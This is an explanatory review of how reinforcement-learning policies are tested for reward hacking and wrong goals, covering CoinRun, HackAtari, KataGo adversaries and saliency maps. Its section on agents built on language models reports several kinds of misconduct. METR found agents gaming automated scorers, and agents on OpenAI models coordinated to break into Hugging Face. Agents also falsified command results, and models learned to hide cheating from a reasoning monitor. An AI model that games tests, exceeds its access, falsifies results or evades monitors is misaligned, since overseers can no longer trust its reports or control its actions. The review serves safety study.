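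Murray and colleagues credit the study with testing its policy on three independent sets of records, but they doubt the size of the benefit. Taken together, randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a 5 per cent lower risk of death, with an uncertainty range that included no benefit. The OVISS records also left out important influences on survival, such as which antibiotics patients received, and Murray and colleagues say relatively small unrecorded differences between patients could have influenced the result.

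Murray and colleagues also criticise the reward, which included −20 for a death and +1 each time the norepinephrine dose fell. On these two terms alone, and without discounting, 21 dose reductions over a long stay would outweigh a death. The boat in CoastRunners exploited a reward with the same weakness, although there is no evidence that the vasopressin policy did so. They suggest testing for this by retraining the policy with a penalty for death that the smaller rewards combined can never exceed.

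As in the earlier sepsis studies, nobody had used the policy to treat patients. Only a trial in which doctors follow its advice for some patients and not for others could show whether the policy saves lives.

### Agents built on language models

A language model can act as an agent if software lets it run commands, write programs and use the internet over many steps. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding code that passes automated tests. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Many of these models also write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators have a written record that they lacked for the boat and the sliding robot.

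In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models were reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints a table of how often this happened under five different instructions. The rate was 80 per cent with the original instructions, and it didn't change when METR added a request not to cheat. It was 95 per cent when METR asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, and 70 per cent when METR asked it not to reward hack. Rogero doesn't give the number of runs, so the differences may be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

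A more serious case followed in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

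Unintentional flaws in the benchmark made many of the agents' tasks impossible to solve as intended. The agents looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

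Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They could reconstruct which agent had done what, and why, by matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote or read them. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages to check how complete the transcripts were, and concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

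The investigation had several limits:

- The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.
- About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained command results that the agents had falsified. All the falsifications that METR saw were small tests, but it could not rule out more elaborate ones.
- OpenAI had shut down the main model involved, so METR could not rerun it under different conditions.
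- How training had produced the behaviour was outside the agreed scope, as was the question of whether similar incidents had happened before.

Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they tried to mislead the scorer. The cause remains uncertain. Training may have rewarded cheating directly, or the models may have learned a goal such as passing tests by any means and applied it in a new situation.

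Investigators could read the agents' reasoning in ordinary English, but according to Rogero, OpenAI first learned that its agents were misusing an internal system when that system crashed. The record was far too long for a few people to read in full, and it was useful only if somebody read it in time. Readable reasoning can also become misleading. Rogero cites research in which developers penalised models whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in their reasoning, and the models learned to hide the signs but kept cheating.

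### What case reports can and cannot show

A case report can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the agents that behaved as intended. In CoastRunners, one boat that scored highly by circling in a lagoon is enough to show that a high score doesn't always mean a good race.

Suppose the 60 or so cases in Krakovna and colleagues' list came from 6,000 trained agents. The list would be consistent with 1 per cent of the agents being faulty, if researchers noticed and reported every case, or with 50 per cent, if they noticed and reported only one case in 50.

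The well-known cases are also not typical. People are more likely to repeat a story about a burning boat that beats human players than one about a policy that is slightly worse than it should be. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, includes the boat and classifies it as a failure after deployment, although it happened in a research experiment with a video game. Anyone who counted the database's entries to estimate how often deployed systems fail would wrongly include it.

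Studies that examine every run can give a rate, but only for the tasks and models they cover. Rogero reports that two studies found more reward hacking in more capable models, though each found exceptions among one company's models. A third study found less reward hacking in more capable models. Transluce, a research organisation, classified nearly 2 per cent of transcripts of real coding sessions as severe cases of behaviour such as lying about success or evading review. That is far below the rates in METR's 2025 table, which came from a test and counted a different kind of behaviour.

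The Hugging Face incident is hard to convert into a rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority. But because they shared methods and gave one another tasks, and many would probably not have attacked on their own, they are better counted as one large failure than as 1,200 separate ones.

Published cases also over-represent faults that are easy to see, such as those of the boat and the sliding robot. Researchers are less likely to notice and report a misgeneralised goal, because it may not appear during training.

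## Experiments that change the environment or the opponent

Case reports depend on somebody happening to notice a fault. Researchers can also look for faults by training a policy in one setting, changing one thing, and comparing its behaviour before and after the change. Because they choose the change, they can repeat it over thousands of episodes and measure how often the policy fails.

A policy may score lower after the change because it has lost the ability to do the task, because it is pursuing a different goal as ably as before, or because the new task is harder. Researchers tell these explanations apart by watching what the agent does instead, comparing it with a crude policy that ignores the goal, or asking people to play both versions of the task.

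Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for goal-directed behaviour. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for a goal, averaged over all the goals it could have had, with how probable the path would be if the agent only reacted, by a fixed rule, to whatever was directly in front of it. They tried the test on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. A path straight to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that mostly wandered at random had a probability of 0.07. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers usually rely on baselines and on observing the agents.

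### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the video game CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left and has to get past pits, lava and monsters to reach a coin. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels with widely varying layouts, but the coin is always at the far right.

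Langosco and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. The result was consistent across training runs with different random seeds.

An agent that always runs right will still collect some coins by accident, so the experiment needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would collect the coin if it could not see it. Their agents collected it slightly more often than that, even when the coin was at the end of every training level, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

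Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with a different baseline. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference is too large to be chance, but the researchers think the trained agent did better because it avoided monsters, not because it looked for coins. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Without the baseline, a tester could have concluded from the 59 per cent score that the agent was looking for coins but was only moderately good at getting them.

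Several wrong goals could explain this behaviour. The agent might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall that was always beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested which of these it had learned by letting it pass through the end wall. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it, so its goal was to go right.

The same agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates over 950 images. Anyone inferring the agent's goal from these estimates would have wrongly concluded that the goal was to reach the wall.

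In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had left open whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was a mistake.

The proxy goal can match the true goal only partly. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless.

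CoinRun also has a simple remedy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues reproduced the original failure and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Both remedies require the designer to know that the coin's position needs to vary.

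### Easier versions of Atari games

CoinRun shows that an agent can learn a wrong goal in a game whose design allows it. With HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games, researchers can look for shortcuts in games that have been standard tests for more than a decade. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced the set with 50 variations on 16 games, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with more than 224 variations on 33. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers alter them by overwriting values in the console's simulated memory while the game runs.

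Blüml and colleagues tested Atari agents mainly on simplified versions of their games. If a game becomes easier and a skilled agent starts to lose, it must have relied on something other than the skills the game seems to require. Earlier studies had used harder versions, where a lower score proves little because people also do worse when a game gets harder. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. Any player who has learned to cross while avoiding cars should find this trivial.

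They tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. (The paper once gives 30, but its list contains 32.) Each agent had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, or 40 million in a few cases, and got no further training. To check that the changes simplified the games, the researchers recruited people online to play one variation of each of 15 games. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers kept the results of 128, excluding those who had stopped playing or reported technical problems.

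The table gives scores before and after the change for people and for agents trained with three standard methods (DQN, PPO and IMPALA). The IMPALA agents also use a more elaborate network. Each average excludes the best and worst quarters of that player's or agent's episodes.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
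| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| River Raid: shooting restricted | 2,407 → 13,223 | 14,030 → 757 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Some changes also alter how many points a player can get by luck, so Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of a player who presses buttons at random. If M is a player's score and R the random player's score, the change in performance is

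((M − R in the altered game) − (M − R in the original)) / |M − R in the original|

In Freeway, the random player scored 0 in the original game and 0.5 with the cars stopped. Relative to these baselines, people improved by 99 per cent, IMPALA by 4 per cent, and DQN lost about 100 per cent, which means it did no better than random play.

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. Every type of agent did worse on average across the 32 variations. IMPALA still scored above professional human testers on average, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

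The researchers also tested agents that receive an object-centric state instead of pixels. One of these, SCoBots, had been developed by Delfosse and colleagues and uses decision trees over object properties as its policies. It had the smallest overall drop of any agent, 20 per cent, and lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the object-centric agents, because their inputs describe what and where an object is. But all of them, including SCoBots, did much worse in most games when the rules or the behaviour of other characters changed. A readable policy can therefore still depend on a shortcut, although people have a better chance of finding the shortcut because they can read the policy.

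The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The instructions for Freeway included "All cars are stopped", so at least some players knew what had changed, while the agents weren't told. People also had more practice by the time they reached the altered game, and no control group played the original a second time. Their scores started low, so they had plenty of room to improve. These weaknesses make the size of the human gains uncertain, but they can't explain why an agent that crossed the road 27 times in traffic couldn't cross it when all the cars were stopped.

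It is less clear what the agents' failures have in common. Blüml and colleagues treat them as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts and pursue the wrong goals, but some look more like a loss of ability. When they changed the colours in River Raid, the DQN agent's score fell from 14,030 to 439 and PPO's from 16,186 to 368, while random play scored 1,476. Agents that do worse than random play after a colour change have probably stopped recognising what is on the screen. The failure in Kangaroo is partly due to the reward. Agents learned to punch monkeys and not to rescue the baby kangaroo, but the game gives points for both.

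Not every simplification lowered scores. When the enemy aircraft in Star Gunner were held still, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106. All these agents learned a single Atari game from scratch. Developers train the most capable AI models of 2026 very differently, so these results are not evidence about those models.

### Predicting and preventing wrong goals

If researchers could predict which goal a training process will produce, they would know what to test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes containing coloured shapes. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and 96 more to reach one kind of object and then another. After training, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. There were 24 kinds of object, and each agent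 played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

Nothing in training had taught the agents to choose between objects, so they could have behaved erratically. Brown and Young tested whether each agent's choices were consistent by giving every object a score s, like a chess player's rating. Under this model, the probability that the agent prefers object A to object B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

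When fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, against 50 per cent for guessing. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences about objects they had never had to choose between.

These preferences depended on the whole history of training. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after learning to pursue a different one. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents favoured it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's other features. Swapping the order of the two training stages could change the final preferences considerably.

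Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred the right colour to the right shape. The two studies used different objects and networks, and together they suggest that there is no simple rule for predicting which feature an agent will rely on.

Brown and Young also developed a way to predict an agent's preferences from its training history without running the agent. It represents the agent by a few numbers related to how much the agent values different features, and simulates training by repeatedly adjusting these numbers in the direction that would earn more reward. They extended their data to 298 agents from 190 training histories, some with distracting objects in the maze, and report that the predictions were accurate even for types of training history they had not used to fit the method. But the researchers had chosen the colours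 and shapes in these mazes themselves, and in most real tasks nobody has a complete list of the features an agent might come to value.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to prevent wrong goals without knowing in advance what they would be. Because rare failures barely lower the average return, they propose minimising the largest *regret* instead of maximising that average. The regret of a policy π in a situation θ is the difference between the best possible return and the return the policy gets:

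regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the expected return and π′ ranges over all policies. In the corridor example, when the coin is in cell 3 and the agent starts in cell 6, "go to the coin" has a return of 0.81 and "go right" has a return of 0, so "go right" has a regret of 0.81. If one training episode in a hundred is like this, "go right" lowers the average return by only 0.0081. An adversary that chooses the situations with the highest regret would keep presenting this kind of episode until the agent learned to go to the coin.

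Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the method works if training comes close enough to its objective. If a policy can observe everything relevant about its situation, some policy does as well as possible in every situation, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every situation, and therefore in any mixture of situations after deployment.

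Real training methods only approximate this. The researchers compared them with ordinary training in three mazes: one where cheese usually lay in a corner, one where it usually lay on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the true goal from the proxy, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10 per cent in two of the mazes and 1 per cent in the one with the dish, so the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

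The regret-based methods keep a store of levels in which the agent seems to be doing badly, and train on those more often. With the cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of these methods learned the right goal when only 1 per cent of levels distinguished the goals. The best method also made random edits to its stored levels and had access to the exact best return for each level. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that the researchers tried.

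Outside simple mazes, however, nobody knows the exact best return for a level. A practical substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely achieved a high return by luck in the levels that mattered, so this estimate was too low. The method that edited levels then did worse than ordinary training. The approach also assumes that the training system can produce levels that distinguish the goals, and that the reward is correct in them.

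Armstrong and colleagues' method needs less information about the reward. An agent explored, without reward, 50 CoinRun levels with the coin in random places. The algorithm then produced two hypotheses, that the original reward was for reaching the right-hand end and that it was for reaching the coin. After a person chose between them by comparing two pictures, the agent continued training on its own estimate of the reward and got the coin in 71.70 per cent of the test levels. Without the person's choice, an agent that pursued both goals got it in 65.42 per cent. Because the algorithm is proprietary to the company Aligned AI, outsiders can't tell how well it would work on other tasks. The algorithm also needed levels with the coin moved to tell the hypotheses apart.

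### Opponents that learn to win

In two-player games, researchers can use a second agent to search for the first agent's weaknesses. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020, using contests between simulated robots, and called the second agent an *adversarial policy*. It can only act in the shared environment like any other player, and cannot tamper with the first agent, its victim, or with what the victim sees. According to Wang and colleagues, the victims in those contests played below human level, and an adversary could often win just by causing small changes in their actions.

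Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It learned by playing against itself, which should remove obvious weaknesses, and it plays far better than any human. It also looks ahead, and its strength depends on how many positions it examines for each move. The adversary trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it learned to win. It could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

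The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

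They trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it found a completely different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without look-ahead. It won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough look-ahead for KataGo to play much better than the best humans.

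Human amateurs can beat this adversary, so it hadn't become a strong Go player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games. Without help from a computer, he then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

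KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, the adversary began to win again with a slightly different form of the attack.

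Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. Each row gives the win rate of an adversary trained after the defence was in place.

| KataGo version | Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | none | 10 million | 72% |
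| May 2023 | practice against ring attacks | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | more such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | more such practice | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | practice against two newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' own | nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Researchers' own | nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91 per cent win rate against the December 2023 version came from another new kind of attack. The adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The other successful attacks on the defended versions were all variants of the ring attack.

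In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. The final KataGo beat all eight earlier adversaries. But a new adversary that had never encountered the intermediate versions won 81 per cent of games against it when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, with less than 5 per cent as much training computation. The ninth adversary in the series won 42 per cent even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

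These defences made KataGo harder to beat. Attacks on the defended versions generally had lower win rates at high levels of look-ahead, and Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each gain in win rate than against the undefended program. They think much more adversarial training might make the computation needed for an attack impractical. As of June 2024, however, none of the defences had stopped a newly trained adversary from winning regularly, although human players easily learn to avoid the trap.

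### What the tester needs to know in advance

The experiments differ in how much the tester has to guess. In CoinRun, someone had to think of moving the coin. The game's creators, who designed it to test whether agents generalise, had varied nearly everything else about the levels. HackAtari also depends on people's ideas about what to change, and someone has to find the right place in each game's memory to make the change. A policy that passes all of HackAtari's variations may still rely on something nobody thought to change.

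Designers who train on high-regret levels don't have to guess that the position of the cheese matters, but their level generator has to be able to move it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, when the original supply of levels included none that distinguished the goals, the method could succeed only if its random edits could create some.

Training an adversarial opponent requires the least guidance from the tester. Wang and colleagues gave their opponent the rules of Go, a reward for winning and access to KataGo's network, and it found a weakness they had not described to it. But this works only if an opponent's actions can affect the policy and the tester can run the policy an enormous number of times. The sepsis policies meet neither condition, because there is no opponent and researchers have only a fixed set of hospital records.

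The tester may still have to guide the search, because once an adversary has found one way to win, training does not push it to find another. The ring attack appeared only after the researchers had blocked the passing trick. To find other kinds of attack, Tseng and colleagues started some adversaries from an early stage of training, before the ring strategy had developed. One of these learned the attack with the two stones.

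A failed search for weaknesses is also weak evidence that a policy is safe. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to exploit, but the ninth adversary later beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had merely got stuck during training. Someone who had stopped searching after one of them could have wrongly concluded that the defence was working.

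Finding a failure does not explain it either. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. The weakness is therefore not limited to KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches and was suspected of having trouble recognising a large ring. They now suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program faces only opponents that choose moves the way it does, but they have not shown this.

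## Inspecting the network itself with saliency maps and feature analysis

To find the cause of a failure, researchers can look inside the network, either by mapping which parts of the input affect its output or by working out what its internal units respond to. Both methods examine the network that the designers will deploy, rather than a surrogate that might not match it. But people still have to interpret the results, and they can misinterpret them.

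### How to make a saliency map

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, gave a recipe for agents that play from the screen. Their networks receive a grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels and produce a number called a logit for each action. The higher an action's logit is relative to the others, the more probable the action. To map one frame:

1. Choose a point and blur the image around it. The blur is strongest at the point and fades over several pixels, so a ball there becomes a smudge while the rest of the frame stays sharp.
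2. Run the network on the altered frame and note the new logits.
3. Take the difference between the old and new logits for each action, square the differences, add them up and halve the total.
4. Colour the point according to this score, with stronger colour for a higher score.
5. Repeat for every fifth pixel across and down, which makes 256 points, and enlarge the result to cover the frame.

If z_k is the logit of action k for the original frame and z′_k its logit after blurring, the score is

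S = ½ × Σ (z_k − z′_k)²

where the sum runs over the actions. Suppose the logits for up, down and stay are 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 0. The ball's score is then ½ × (1 + 1 + 0) = 1. If blurring the score display changes nothing, the display scores 0 and stays uncoloured. Greydanus and colleagues coloured this map blue and made a second one, in red, for the critic's estimate of future reward.

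### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues built an agent that did well for the wrong reasons to test whether saliency maps could expose it. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the action that a strong expert agent would most probably take. They then trained networks to predict the expert's actions. A network could do this by reading the hints and ignoring the game. Control networks received random hints, so they had to use the game.

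After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The maps showed a clear difference in all three games they tried. (They also showed the maps to 31 students, and later user studies such as *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) have included saliency maps too.)

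This was an easy test for the saliency maps because the hints appeared on the screen away from everything that mattered in the game, and the researchers knew where to look. A shortcut that uses an object with a legitimate role in the game would be harder to recognise.

The researchers also interpreted maps of agents with no planted fault. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the agent set up this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent was predictable. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the opponent.

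In Ms. Pac-Man, the saliency maps of some weak agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. The maps were useful here because they prompted the researchers to check the reward, which had no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### Testing the claims people draw from maps

Such checks were rare. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that relied on saliency maps for claims about agents' behaviour, 46 claims in total. Further experimental evidence supported only three of them. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

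Atrey and colleagues proposed stating each claim as a prediction and testing it by changing the game. They used versions of Atari games in which they could move objects directly, so the altered frames were ones the game could produce. They tested three claims with three kinds of saliency map.

The first concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks, and a saliency map may highlight the area around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should highlight the tunnel wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened or strengthened depending on the direction of the shift. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, although the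 map may have been accurate if the agent responds to tunnels only in certain places.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character, which suggested that the agent might be using the score to track its place on a memorised route. The researchers fixed the display at one number, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, but the display's brightness varied over time in nearly the same way as in the unaltered game. The map had correctly shown that the display mattered, but the display's brightness was almost no help in predicting how much harm a change would do. The correlations between the change in brightness and the change in reward ranged from 0.04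 to 0.27, and all but one could have been due to chance.

The third claim was that enemies in Amidar light up on the saliency map when they come close to the player, suggesting that the agent had learned to avoid nearby enemies. The researchers were sceptical about saliency maps, but had formed this impression themselves by watching them. Over 1,000 frames, two of the five enemies showed a statistically significant relation between distance and brightness, but in opposite directions. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

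These tests show that a claim can look obvious on a saliency map and still fail a simple test. They covered two games and agents trained with one algorithm, so they do not show how often such claims are wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses rather than to explain behaviour.

### Why sensitivity is not the same as use

A saliency map measures how much the output changes when part of the image changes, but it does not show how the network uses that part. For example, one policy for the corridor with the coin might step towards the coin and another might step away from it. Blurring the coin could change their logits by the same amounts in opposite directions, and the two maps would be identical because the recipe squares the changes.

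The score can also be high when behaviour does not change. If blurring an object adds 1 to every logit, the action probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits. With three actions, the object would still score 1.5, which is higher than the ball's score in the Pong example.

Saliency maps can also miss things the network relies on. Blurring an empty patch of background leaves it empty, so the map won't highlight that patch even if the network relies on its being empty. If two objects give the same information and the network can use either, blurring one may change little, and the map may highlight neither. Blurred frames also never occur in the game, so the network has not been trained on them, and its response to them may be a poor guide to how it responds to real changes.

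A saliency map can also correctly highlight an object that matters to the agent for a reason the viewer does not suspect. Delfosse and colleagues found that maps for Pong agents highlighted the player, the ball and the opponent, as expected, but the agents played no better than random when the opponent was hidden.

A saliency map describes only one frame. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limitation in a related method, which assigns each input a share of the credit for a decision. That method explains the decision in a particular state but gives no global understanding of the agent.

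### Adding up maps and checking them against behaviour

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove some of the guesswork from reading saliency maps. They added up the map's colour on each object over 50 frames to get numbers they could compare between agents. They mostly made the maps with a method that works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to divide the output among the parts of the input that contributed to it. They then tested whether the numbers corresponded to differences in behaviour.

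The researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. The bricks received about 60 per cent of the total saliency for agents trained with DQN and a variant, QR-DQN, but about 20 per cent for agents trained with PPO and another method, A2C. Three other ways of making saliency maps also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The reward in the original game would not have revealed this weakness, because QR-DQN agents scored about as well as those trained with PPO and A2C.

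This is good evidence that saliency maps can point to a hidden weakness. However, maps are best suited to finding this kind of weakness, because they measure sensitivity to changes in pixels and the test changed pixels. They may not reveal that a policy has learned the wrong goal.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a ball to Pong that earned no reward. The agents' saliency maps still gave it some weight. In trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, the agents mostly chose the one that earned reward but sometimes went for the other.

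In a third experiment, agents controlled a simulated arm that had to press the right one of four buttons. They relied heavily on information about the arm's position, and the researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with moving buttons relied more on seeing the buttons, which fits this explanation. But the two groups were trained differently, so moving the buttons for the original agents would have been a more direct test.

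### Features of a CoinRun network

A saliency map relates a network's output to pixels, while *feature analysis* examines the layers in between, where some units may respond to whole objects. In 2020, researchers analysed the features of a CoinRun network in detail after training it for about 2 billion time steps. The network chose actions and also estimated the probability of reaching the coin, slightly discounted for delay.

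They concentrated on the third of the network's five image-processing layers, because they found it much harder to interpret the others. First they calculated how much each unit in that layer contributed to the estimate. They did this by scaling the layer's activity up from zero to its actual level in ten steps and measuring at each step how sensitive the estimate was to each unit. If a is the activity of a unit, its contribution is

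a × (average sensitivity of the estimate to that unit over the steps)

The contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with the whole layer set to zero, apart from a small numerical error. Positive contributions indicate something good for the agent, and negative ones indicate something bad.

The researchers then used a standard statistical method to reduce the layer's many channels to a few features. To find out what a feature detected, they collected the pieces of screen that activated it most strongly. Some features responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and others to enemies moving left. The researchers displayed the contributions over the game as it was played, which let them trace the agent's mistakes step by step.

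In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The network had no memory, so it steered the agent too far to the right in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the platform where the agent was going to land moved out of view.

The researchers also found "hallucinations", where a feature responded to an object that was not there. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. Another time it dropped from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the agent's own crouching figure activated the buzzsaw feature. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so the failures came from hidden objects rather than hallucinations.

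To test their interpretation, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a particular feature. If the feature detected buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play normally. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
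|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The edits had the predicted effects, though the third network also hit more enemies that were moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them. The edited network did much better than that, so the feature must have been only one of the ways it detected buzzsaws.

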